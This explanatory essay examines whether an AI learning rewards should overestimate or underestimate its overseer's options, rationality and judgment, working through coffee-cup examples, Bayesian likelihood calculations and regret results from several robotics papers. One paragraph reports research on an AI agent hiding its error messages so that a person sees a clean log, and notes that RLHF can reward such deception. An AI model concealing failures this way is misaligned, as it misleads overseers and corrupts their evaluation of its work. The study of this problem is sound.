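# Should an AI Overestimate or Underestimate What Its Overseer Can Express?

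## What an AI assumes about the person overseeing it

An AI system that learns from a person, its overseer, has to infer what the person wants from what the person does, such as giving a demonstration, a rating or a correction, or pressing the off switch. Researchers call this reward inference, because they write what the overseer wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, higher when the overseer likes it better. The reward function is in the overseer's head, as the roboticist Anca Dragan put it in her talk *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), so the AI needs a model of the overseer to infer it from the feedback. Every such model assumes some level of ability in the overseer, and that assumption is always somewhat wrong. A designer can lean towards assuming too much ability or too little, and the two mistakes do different kinds of damage.

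*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) considers a person who steers a robot arm by joystick and wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could keep the cup roughly level, but this person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. From the robot's perspective, the person may have wanted to spill the coffee, or may have wanted to keep it upright and could do no better. The recorded motion is the same either way, so the robot's conclusion has to depend on what it assumes the person could have done instead.

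### From a choice to a belief

Reward inference usually runs on Bayes' theorem. The robot begins with a prior, a set of probabilities over candidate reward functions. For each candidate it computes a likelihood: how probable the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one. It multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The likelihood normally comes from the Boltzmann-rational model:

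P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every c′ in C

Here c is what the person did, r is a candidate reward function, and r(c) is the number it gives to c. The choice set C is all the feedback the person could have given, and c′ stands for each member of C in turn. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

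In the coffee case, the robot's conclusion depends heavily on the choice set C. Suppose the robot considers two candidate rewards equally likely at first. One falls from 0 for a full cup to −1 for an empty one as more coffee spills, and the other rises from 0 to 1. Let β be 5. If the robot thinks the person could have spilled none of the coffee, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it, then spilling three quarters has a likelihood of about 2% if the person wants the cup upright and 20% if they want a spill. The robot ends up 92% sure that the person wants a spill. But if C contains only what this person can really do, which is to spill three quarters or everything, the same demonstration, prior and β give likelihoods of 78% and 22%, and the robot is 78% sure that the person wants the cup upright.

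*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the same formula fits many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations, once someone specifies the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding function" that translates each option into robot behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories (recorded or planned movements) shown to the person. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person might have demonstrated, and in a physical correction, all the pushes they might have given the arm. A stop command is a choice between pressing the button and leaving it alone. The grounding function translates pressing it into a trajectory that freezes at that moment, and leaving it alone into the rest of the robot's plan. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme for six kinds of feedback, including numerical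 ratings, where the options are the points on the scale.

Even for something as simple as an off switch, the designer has to decide which options belong in the person's choice set. Jeon and colleagues include two options, while *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) includes one for every moment at which the person could have stopped the robot. In the second model, a late stop is also evidence that the person preferred stopping then to stopping earlier. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may have the wrong choice set, because nobody observes an implicit one.

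### Five places to be wrong about a person

An AI first makes an assumption about which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and never notices the cheaper, fuller bag on the same shelf. A robot that includes both bags in the choice set, the options it assumes the shopper chose from, infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. It has overestimated the overseer by counting an option the person did not effectively have. A robot underestimates the overseer when it leaves out an option the person considered and rejected, and it then loses the evidence that the rejection provides about the person's preferences.

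In the Boltzmann model, β sets how much noise the robot expects in the overseer's choices. Setting it too high overestimates the overseer by treating mistakes as deliberate choices, and setting it too low does the reverse. Noise is easy to confuse with a lack of options, because both produce poor demonstrations. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Its demonstrators are competent people whose joystick controls only some of the arm's axes at a time, so they reach the right goal by a slow, segmented route. A low β would describe them badly, because they choose well among the few movements available. Ghosal and colleagues report that researchers often omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or use one value for every type of feedback. A constant β also can't represent an overseer who is still learning what they like. *Learning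 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model describes a failure to optimise the true reward, not a process of learning it.

People also sometimes act to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who only wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a "pedagogic" person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person takes the pavement. With even prior odds and no noise, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that grass is forbidden, because a pedagogic person would otherwise have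 walked on it. The robot therefore infers too much if it overestimates the person by assuming an intention to teach that they lack, and too little if it misses a real one.

An AI also makes assumptions about what its overseer can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees a clean log has to guess whether the installation failed silently, and they judge the agent by that guess. The paper therefore models the person as judging by the reward they expect given what they saw, rather than the reward for what happened. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs, assumes that the person saw everything. This overestimate can reward deception. The opposite mistake would be to discount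 a complaint from someone who had read the whole log.

The last assumption is about judgment. An overseer can see everything relevant, have every option open and still reach the wrong verdict, erring in the same direction each time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem, from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, as an example. People read about a woman who was once a politically active philosophy student, and most then rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Collecting more answers would average out random noise but would mostly repeat this error, because it is systematic. Horter and colleagues point out that RLHF nonetheless typically uses one fixed β for all annotators and all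 questions. An AI that overestimates its overseer's judgment takes such verdicts as what the person would want on reflection, while one that underestimates it throws away sound verdicts.

### Why nobody can simply get it right

It is hard for an AI to model its overseer correctly, partly because people differ, and the same person differs from one task to the next. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) had twelve wheelchair users operate a robot arm in a kitchen, switching between four control modes to move the arm, turn its wrist and close its gripper. With the joystick alone, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on every step of a drinking task except opening the cabinet, where success fell to 39%. That step required arm and wrist movements together, and several participants avoided the wrist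 mode altogether. Participants also had trouble with the view. One said while pouring popcorn kernels, "I can't see all the angles I need to see." A robot learning from these twelve people would therefore have needed different assumptions about their options and what they could see at different steps of the same job.

What an overseer can express also depends on the interface. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm by guiding it physically, by joystick and by hand gestures, then replayed the recordings. For picking up a peg, joystick recordings succeeded 99% of the time and physical guidance 88%. For wrapping a cable, joystick recordings succeeded 53% of the time and physical guidance 58%. Eight people are too few to rank the methods with confidence, but most failures were problems such as slipped grasps and poor alignment,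 and few came from misunderstanding the goal. The teachers knew what they wanted but could not always show it. Results can vary just as widely between individuals. *Smooth Operator* (2026), a study of software that maps a person's hand movements onto a robot hand, reports "extreme performance gaps between novice and expert operators".

The robot can't learn any of this directly from the feedback, and waiting doesn't help much. People give demonstrations to show what they want, so they have no reason to display the full range of what they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey give an example in which a person can only tilt the mug or flip it over, and wants it upright. With β at 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen a flip after 50 demonstrations.

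A more basic difficulty is that ability and desire can each explain the same behaviour. A clumsy person who wants the cup upright and a skilled one who wants it emptied can produce identical recordings. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an AI cannot learn both how a person chooses and what they value without further assumptions, which the person's behaviour cannot supply. Dragan, who has spent much of her career on models of people, called the noisy-rational model "completely wrong" in her talk, though she added that it can be useful.

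### Three meanings of "safer"

If an AI can't avoid some error in estimating what its overseer can express, its designer would want to know whether overestimating or underestimating is safer. Researchers have meant at least three things by "safer".

One is avoiding overconfidence. The usual measure of confidence is entropy, which is high when a belief spreads over many possibilities and low when it concentrates on a few. Jonnavittula and Losey compare the robot's entropy with that of an ideal learner who knows the true choice set. In the coffee example, the ideal learner is 78% sure of "upright" and has an entropy of 0.77 bits. The robot that imagined five options has an entropy of 0.39 bits, so it is overconfident. A robot that thought the person had no other option would learn nothing from what they did. It would stay at even odds, with an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two candidates.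 However, entropy doesn't measure whether a belief is correct, so a robot 92% sure of the right answer would also have an entropy of 0.39 bits.

Another meaning concerns the worst case, the most harmful belief that a mistaken assumption can produce. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that underestimating the choice set has the better worst case, under assumptions that need scrutiny. How good that worst case is in practice depends on the fallback, which is whatever the AI does when it has learned little. The robot at even odds expects the same reward from every trajectory because its two candidates cancel out, so its belief gives it no reason to prefer one. If its fallback is to leave the cup on the table and ask, the person loses a few seconds. If it runs a factory routine that nobody designed for open cups, its ignorance could do as much harm as a wrong belief.

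The third is low average regret. Regret is how much less reward the robot gets by acting on its belief than it would under a benchmark, which varies between papers. Jonnavittula and Losey use the best possible behaviour under the true reward, so their regret can never fall below zero. Freedman and colleagues use what the robot would have done had it known the true choice set. Their regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot towards the truth. A regret of zero therefore means perfect behaviour in the first paper, but in the second it means only that the mistake about the choice set lost no reward.

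Average regret and worst-case regret can favor different robots. Suppose ten people use the coffee robot, and nine of them can keep the cup level. Emptying the cup loses 1 unit of reward, and leaving it on the table loses 0.2. A robot that assumes everyone can keep the cup level empties only the tenth person's cup, so its average regret is 0.1 and its worst case is 1. A robot that learns nothing from anyone and leaves every cup on the table has a regret of 0.2 with every user, which is a better worst case but twice the average. If three of the ten users were unskilled, the first robot's average regret would rise to 0.3, and the second robot would do better by both standards. The better choice depends on the mix of users and on how much reward the robot loses by leaving the cup on the table, neither of which the Boltzmann formula provides.

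*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) found a similar split in theory. A person can differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead it to infer a badly wrong reward, if the differences fall on exactly the actions in the robot's data. But under a condition called log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. Roughly, the condition rules out people who come to like an option less as its reward rises. Dragan said in her talk that this is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost". The paper gives no such bound on the robot's performance, because in some environments a small error in the reward makes a large difference to what happens.

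## The worst-case argument for underestimating what a person can demonstrate

Jonnavittula and Losey's argument for underestimating people applies to one use of the estimate, inferring a reward from demonstrations. They work out how far a mistaken choice set can move the robot's belief from that of an ideal learner that knows the true set. They were interested in assistive robots, whose users often can't demonstrate what they want. Losey (2025) still lists this among the field's basic difficulties in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a review of his laboratory's work. He writes that people give a robot little data, and that the data is "often worse than the policy they want the robot to learn".

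### The propositions and their proofs

Here C_H is the person's true choice set and C_R is the robot's version of it. Jonnavittula and Losey make three assumptions. The first is that the person is perfectly rational, meaning that they always give the best demonstration they can. The second is that the two sets are nested, so C_R contains all of C_H plus some options the person lacks if the robot overestimates them, and only some of C_H if it underestimates them. The third is that C_R includes the demonstration the robot has just seen. This third assumption is weak. As Freedman and colleagues remark, a robot that sees a person do something it thought impossible has learned that its model is wrong, and should revert to "some safe baseline policy". Nesting is a stronger assumption, because a real robot will probably credit a person with some options they lack and miss others they have.

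Perfect rationality turns the Boltzmann formula into a test that each candidate reward either passes or fails. As β grows without limit, the likelihood of a demonstration c goes to 1 under any candidate that ranks c above everything else in the choice set, and to 0 under any candidate that ranks something else higher. (Ties complicate the sums but not the idea.) Bayes' theorem then deletes the candidates that fail and rescales the rest. The survivors are

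S(C) = { r : r(c) ≥ r(c′) for every c′ in C }

To stay in S(C), a candidate has to pass a comparison with every option in C. Adding options can remove candidates but never bring one back, so a robot that overestimates the person keeps the same candidates as the ideal learner or fewer. If all the candidates started out equally likely, entropy is the logarithm of the number that remain, so the robot's entropy is at most the ideal learner's. In this sense, overestimating makes a robot overconfident, or "risk-seeking" in Jonnavittula and Losey's terms.

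At worst, a robot that overestimates what a person can demonstrate becomes certain of the wrong reward. Suppose a person wants a full cup of coffee but can only spill three quarters of it or all of it, and so spills three quarters. The robot gives even odds to the person wanting a full cup or a cup exactly a quarter full. Spilling three quarters is better than spilling everything under both rewards, so the ideal learner stays at even odds. But if the robot assumes the person could also have spilled nothing, it concludes that someone who wanted a full cup would have done that. It then rules out the true reward and becomes certain of the false one. No later demonstration can correct this, because the true reward now has a probability of zero.

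Underestimating takes options out of C, which removes comparisons, so it can only bring candidate rewards back. The true reward always survives, because the demonstration was the best option in C_H and must also be the best in any part of C_H that includes it. On these assumptions, the worst underestimating can do is leave the robot with exactly the prior it began with, which happens when C_R holds only the demonstration and every candidate passes.

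The survival of the true reward seems a better reason to underestimate people than any argument about entropy, because it means the robot never ends up giving the truth a lower probability than it started with, whatever the prior was. The entropy result, by contrast, requires the candidates to start out equally likely. If a robot gives one reward a 90% probability and two others 5% each, ruling out the first raises its entropy from 0.57 bits to 1 bit. The result also requires at least one candidate to survive, and in the original coffee example neither does.

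### The coffee cup, one option at a time

In that example, the two candidate rewards are the share of the coffee kept and the share spilled, and they start out equally likely. The person can spill 75% or 100%, and spills 75%. If a perfectly rational person could also have spilled 0, 25 or 50%, they would never have chosen 75%, since 0% is better for someone who wants the coffee and 100% is better for someone who wants it gone. The demonstration then has zero probability under both rewards, so Bayes' theorem can't give a posterior. The robot needs a finite β, which makes the demonstration unlikely instead of impossible.

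With β at 5, an option's weight for someone who wants to keep the coffee is exp(5 × share kept). That comes to 148.4 for a full cup, then 42.5, 12.2 and 3.5 as the spill grows, and 1 for an empty cup, or 207.6 in all. For someone who wants a spill the same weights apply in reverse order. If the robot assumes all five options, the demonstration has a likelihood of 3.5/207.6, or 1.7%, under "keep upright" and 42.5/207.6, or 20.5%, under "spill". The belief in "keep upright" is then 1.7/(1.7 + 20.5), which is about 0.08. Repeating the sum for smaller choice sets gives this:

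| Spills the robot thinks possible | Likelihood if the person wants it upright | Likelihood if the person wants a spill | Belief in "keep upright" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% only | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75, 100% (the truth) | 78% | 22% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 50, 75, 100% | 21% | 21% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100% | 6% | 21% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 2% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.39 |

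The top and bottom rows match the propositions' predictions, but the rows in between do not. A robot that adds a single impossible option, spilling half, is back at 0.50, because the demonstration now sits midway between a better result for someone who wants the coffee and a better result for someone who wants it gone. This robot overestimates the person and is less confident than the ideal learner at every value of β. A robot that adds two impossible options has the same entropy as the ideal learner but favours the wrong reward. In this example, a slight overestimate and the most extreme underestimate leave the robot with the same belief, so entropy is a poor guide to which robot is wrong. Freedman and colleagues' simulations even reversed the expected pattern, with robots that assumed too few options overconfident on average.

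More demonstrations widen the gap between the extremes. If the person spills three quarters five times in a row, the ideal learner becomes 99.8% sure that they want the cup upright. The robot that assumes all five options were available puts that probability at about four in a million, while the robot that assumes only the option it saw was available stays at 50%. More data can't reduce the effect of an error in the choice set, because the robot repeats the error each time it updates.

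### Why the robot can't wait and see

A robot cannot avoid guessing a person's choice set by starting with an empty set and adding whatever it sees the person do. Jonnavittula and Losey explain why in their fourth proposition. People rarely demonstrate the options they dislike, and the robot needs those options for comparison. A perfectly rational person in an unchanging situation would give their best demonstration every time, so the robot would never see any other option.

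Noise in the person's choices helps the robot learn, but slowly. For the person who can only tilt the mug or flip it over, the 29% chance of a flip in 50 demonstrations assumes that a flip is worth one unit of reward less than a tilt. With β at 5, the chance of a flip in any one demonstration is then 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%, and the robot would need 104 demonstrations for an even chance of seeing one. In Jonnavittula and Losey's own user study, people gave at most five demonstrations per task, which would give the robot about a 3% chance. Until it sees a flip, the robot can only compare tilts with other tilts, so it learns nothing about whether the person wants the mug upright.

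Careful people are the hardest to learn from in this way. If β rises to 10, the person chooses better, and the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations falls to 0.2%.

### Inventing the missing options

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot take each demonstration and generate similar or simpler alternatives, on the assumption that someone who managed the demonstration could also have managed something easier.

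Some of the alternatives come from adding noise. If ξ is the recorded trajectory, the robot draws a random number σ and bends the path to ξ′ = ξ + Aσ, where A sets the shape of the bend. This stands for what the person might have produced if their thumb had slipped on the joystick. Others come from assuming that the person did less. Let U be a sequence of joystick commands and g(U) the motion that results. The robot looks for the commands that minimise

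‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

The left-hand term keeps the new motion close to the recorded one, the right-hand term penalises the total amount of input, and λ sets the balance between them. To find steadier alternatives, the robot replaces the penalty with λ Σ ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖², where uᵗ is the command at moment t. This penalises changes in the command between moments, because holding a joystick still is easier than constantly adjusting it. The robot puts all these alternatives into C_R along with the demonstrations and applies the Boltzmann formula as before.

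The coffee example shows why this can work. Suppose the person kept correcting the tilt of the cup and still spilled three quarters of the coffee. The same motion with fewer corrections would have spilled all of it. A robot that compares the two is in the second row of the table, at 0.78, along with the ideal learner. The corrections are good evidence that the person wanted to save the coffee, even though most of it spilled.

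The person may not really have the options the robot invents. A random bend in the path may hold the cup more level than the person ever could, and if it spills only half, the robot is back at 0.50. The method also tends to treat any effort as intentional. If the person knocks the joystick by accident, the sparser alternative leaves the knock out, and the robot may take the difference as a sign that the person wanted it. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that settings such as λ also need tuning, and that the right values may depend on the environment.

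### Four simulations and ten students

The simulations covered a range of values of β and four environments, each of which limited the simulated person in some way. In Lavaworld, the person steers a point towards a goal and tries to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance around the point. In Cartpole they balance an upright pole, and in Lander they land a craft on the moon. Jonnavittula and Losey limited how often the person could change their input in both of these environments, to imitate human reaction times. In Swarm, the person guides three race cars through obstacles but can control only one car at a time.

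Jonnavittula and Losey compared their method with three others. An ideal learner knew the true choice set. A second robot used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards, and assumed that the person could give any demonstration. A third built its alternatives from noise alone, using a modified version of an earlier algorithm, D-REX. They measured how much probability each robot gave to the true reward, and the entropy of its belief. Their own method was good at finding what the simulated person wanted. The robot that assumed any demonstration was possible had less entropy than the ideal learner, and the other two, which underestimated the person, had more. This matches the propositions, even though the simulated people were noisy and not perfectly rational. The task was easy in one respect, because the robots only had to pick from a hand-written set of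 possible rewards.

In the user study, ten Virginia Tech students with an average age of 22 used a joystick with two directions of movement to teach a seven-jointed Franka arm three tasks, each made difficult to demonstrate properly. The first was to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstruction, which required rotating the arm, but the students could control only its position. The second was to stack a marker carefully while the researchers injected noise into the arm's motion. The third was to carry coffee upright, but the arm tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table.

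Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and the robot learned from them using three methods: the one that assumed the student could give any demonstration, the one that used only noise, and Jonnavittula and Losey's. This time the reward could be any weighted sum of several features of the motion. The researchers measured the distance between the true and learned weights, and the regret of the robot's behaviour. With the first method, the robot learned to copy the students' flawed motions. With Jonnavittula and Losey's, it recovered the reward more accurately and produced nearly optimal motions. The students, who saw the methods in varied order, also rated this method higher in a survey about whether the robot had learned the objective and whether they would trust it and use it again.

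Each student judged all three methods, which makes the comparison stronger than a sample of ten would suggest, but the students were all young people at one university, and assistive robots are mostly for other kinds of people. A larger problem is that the researchers made the right demonstration impossible or very difficult in all three tasks, so a robot that assumes people can do anything was bound to struggle. Because there was no task the students could demonstrate well, the study can't show how much worse a robot does when it underestimates a skilled teacher.

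The noise-only robot also underestimated the students, and it did clearly worse than the full method. So a robot needs to do more than underestimate the person to succeed. It also has to pick informative alternatives from among the things the person could have done, and the propositions don't cover how to do that.

### Learning nothing leaves the prior in charge

Jonnavittula and Losey use "risk" to mean confidence, which they measure by entropy. Someone who lives with the robot would mean something more like spilling hot coffee on the floor. The two meanings diverge once the prior favors some possibilities over others.

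Suppose the coffee robot starts out 90% sure that people want their cups emptied, perhaps because it trained in a dishwashing kitchen. If it assumes the person had no other option, it stays at 90% no matter how many demonstrations it sees. It then empties the cup, because that has the higher expected reward. A robot with the same prior that assumed the person had all five options would become 99% sure and also empty the cup. The cautious robot has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the overconfident one 0.07 bits, but each loses the whole cup, a regret of 1. An ideal learner would drop from 90% to 72% after one demonstration and to 42% after two, and would then start keeping the cup level.

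This is consistent with the propositions, because the cautious robot's belief in the truth never fell below its initial 10%. But 10% was too little to change what the robot did. A guarantee that the robot will at worst learn nothing is therefore only as good as the prior it falls back on. If nobody has checked that prior, underestimating the person amounts to ignoring them, however often they repeat themselves.

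*Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a Virginia Tech dissertation, recommends underestimating people's abilities when their demonstrations are poor and they give no corrections afterwards, and describes this strategy as especially useful in homes. It is sensible to worry about unskilled teachers in these settings, but a bad prior would also do the most damage there, because the person gives the robot no further input that could overturn it.

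### Something better to fall back on

A robot that keeps many possible rewards still has to choose how to act. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, though they don't use the Boltzmann model. They give each demonstrator a bound, ε, on how far their behaviour can fall short of the best possible, and keep every reward under which the demonstration falls within that bound. Rating a demonstrator lower means setting a larger ε, which leaves more rewards in the set. The true reward stays in the set as long as no bound is too strict, which is much the same protection that underestimating gives in Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs.

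Applying the method to the cup shows how little that protection can help on its own. The person's motion falls short by 0.75 if they want the coffee kept, and by 0.25 if they want it spilled. Any ε from 0.25 up to 0.75 leaves only the wrong reward, and an ε of 0.75 or more leaves both. No value leaves only the right one, because Kim and colleagues measure the person against the best anyone could do, not against the person's own options.

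They respond by adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. The robot takes a baseline policy that the designer knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators, and picks the reward under which the demonstrators outscore the baseline by the most. If the baseline for the cup is to tip everything out, the person's attempt scores 0.25 above the baseline under "keep upright" and 0.25 below it under "spill", so the robot picks "keep upright". The baseline serves the same purpose as Jonnavittula and Losey's lazier alternative and carries the same risk, because someone has to know which behaviour is worse before the robot has learned what the person wants.

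The bounds can be more useful when there are several demonstrators. Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under that reward, with 0 being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The score for a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Demonstrators can therefore make up for one another's limitations if those limitations differ, but not if they all share the same one, such as an awkward joystick.

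Another way to avoid relying on the prior is to assume that the person at least ends up in the right place. Li and colleagues' robot learns a measure of progress towards the final state of the demonstrations, then finds its own way there, using movements the joystick didn't allow. On a real arm, a robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, and theirs took 12. The method doesn't need to work out the person's choice set, because its reward depends on the states the arm passes through and not on the person's commands. But it does need a clear goal state that the person reaches. The coffee drinker ends every demonstration with a cup that is three quarters empty, so the robot would learn to reach that state faster.

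The remaining option is to ask the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but was too busy with the cup to show it. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, and note that when a feature's β is close to zero, any weight on that feature explains the demonstrations equally well. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

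In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, having the robot name the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. That gain is small, and the researchers had arranged for the robot to always name the right feature. Asking for more demonstrations without any explanation, the obvious fallback for a robot that has learned little, lowered the quality slightly, by 0.018. Showing people what the robot had learned so far lowered it by 0.016.

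This kind of question works better for a person who wasn't paying attention than for one who can't demonstrate what they want. If someone's joystick makes them spill three quarters of the coffee every time, the spill varies very little, so the robot would conclude that they were controlling it carefully and would have no reason to ask about it. If it did ask, they could only spill three quarters again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) identifies the features a person has taught poorly in a similar way, but the robot then shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. A person who can't carry the cup level can still choose the trajectory that keeps it level. The robot also has less to guess about the person's choice set, because it picked both options.

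## When assuming too few options is the worse mistake

A robot that learns from ordinary demonstrations still has to guess the person's choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey advise guessing low, but Freedman and colleagues, who also studied inferring a reward from demonstrations, advise designers to lean towards a large set, which they thought "may lead to more benign misspecification". The two groups disagree partly because Freedman and colleagues looked at average regret, and partly because they allowed for a robot that credits a person with options they lack while overlooking options they have. The nested sets in Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs rule out that mistake.

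### Five ways to get the options wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the choice set in two ways. The first is by how the robot's set relates to the person's: it can be part of the person's set (1), contain all of it and more (2), or only overlap with it (3). The second is by which set contains the best option, meaning the option in either set that ranks highest under the person's true reward. The class is labeled A if both sets contain that option, and B if only the robot's set does, in which case the robot assumes the person could do better than they actually can.

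The coffee cup can illustrate all five classes. Suppose the person always wants the cup full.

- **A1:** An expert could spill any amount, but the robot thinks they could only have spilled none or a quarter.
- **A2:** A fairly steady person could spill none or a quarter, and the robot thinks they could have spilled any amount.
- **A3:** The same steady person faces a robot that thinks the options were none or half.
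- **B2:** A clumsy person can only spill three quarters or everything, and the robot thinks they could have spilled any amount.
- **B3:** The same clumsy person faces a robot that thinks they could have spilled anything from none to three quarters, but not the whole cup.

People in the A rows spill nothing, and people in the B rows spill three quarters. The beliefs below are based on even prior odds and a β of 5. The last column gives mean regret in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, which used a different task.

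| Class | Person's options (% spilled) | Robot's version | Belief in "keep upright" with the true set | Robot's belief | Mean regret in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0, 25 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| A2 | 0, 25 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.78 | 0.99 | −0.04 |
| A3 | 0, 25 | 0, 50 | 0.78 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| B2 | 75, 100 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.228 |
| B3 | 75, 100 | 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 2.059 |

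There is no B1, because a robot whose set is only part of the person's can't assume the person has an option they lack. Freedman and colleagues also leave out the case where the best option is in the person's set but not the robot's, because the person would choose it and reveal the robot's mistake.

"Best" is relative to the two sets, so a case can be in class A even if the person is clumsy. Suppose someone can only spill three quarters or everything, and the robot thinks they could only have spilled three quarters. The best option, spilling three quarters, is in both sets. A robot that underestimates a person in Jonnavittula and Losey's sense is therefore always in class A1, however clumsy the person is. A robot that overestimates them is in A2 if the extra options are all worse than what the person did, and in B2 if any of them is better.

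### Regret on a grid

The simulations used four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The robot started in the upper left corner, could move in eight directions, and had 35 steps to reach a goal in the lower right. The true reward combined 2 points for reaching the goal, a penalty for lava, and a fixed penalty for every step. The robot knew what the goal was worth and had to infer the other two weights.

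For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward. From this collection they randomly drew the person's true set and the robot's mistaken version of it, with six pairs for each class on each grid, for a total of 24 cases per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their set. One robot interpreted it using the true set and another using the mistaken set, and each then acted on the average reward under its belief. The second robot's regret is negative if it earned more than the first.

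The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong choice set usually changed the robot's belief too little to change its route. The means differ because of the minority of cases where the route changed, and a few of those in class B3 had very high regret. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

These averages are less precise than they look. The standard deviation in A1 and A2 was 0.49, which over 24 cases gives a standard error of 0.10, so a mean of 0.04 in either direction is indistinguishable from zero. In B3 the standard error is about 1.3, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the class's total. There is good evidence that B3 can go extremely wrong, but we don't know how often it does so with real people, because Freedman and colleagues drew the sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

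The two kinds of nested mistake can be roughly compared by taking the means at face value. Underestimating loses 0.04. Overestimating gains 0.04 when the extra options are all worse than the demonstration and loses 0.228 when one of them is better. Overestimating therefore does better than underestimating on average only if the extra options include a better one less than about 30% of the time. The rate seems likely to be higher for assistive robots, because their users often can't show what they want.

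Freedman and colleagues' one realistic example is a B2 mistake, a plain overestimate. On a fifth grid, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and considered only routes that ended there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't think of it and gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The robot had no reason to treat the goal as special, so it assumed that the person had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666. It was also less confident about the reward than the robot with the true set, but this caution didn't protect it. A robot that had left the lava-free route out of its set would have avoided the mistake.

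### Why mistakes can cancel

The mean regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let R(X, c) be the reward the robot earns if it treats the demonstration c as a choice from the set X. Suppose the person has set Y and the robot assumes X. The regret is

R(Y, c) − R(X, c)

The sets can also be swapped, so that the person has X and the robot assumes Y. If the person would still give the same demonstration, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c), which is the earlier regret with the opposite sign. If the two arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore zero.

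The first two rows of the table are such a pair. When an expert spills nothing, the robot is less confident if it forgets three of their options, and when a less skilled person spills nothing, it is more confident by exactly the same amount if it imagines they had those three. The less skilled person never had the option of spilling half the cup, but they would have turned it down, so the robot's false assumption happens to lead it to a true conclusion about what they want.

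The theorem has two conditions: each pair of sets must be as likely as its mirror image, and the person must give the same demonstration with either set. The second condition fails in the B classes. If the clumsy person in the B2 row had all five options, they would spill nothing, which a robot that assumed only 75 and 100 were available would have ruled out. The first condition fails when a designer follows either paper's advice, because a robot designed to err in one direction is not equally likely to make the mirror-image mistake. The theorem therefore applies only to a designer with no policy on which way to err, and it can't be used to argue that the direction of the error doesn't matter.

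### The opposite of the truth

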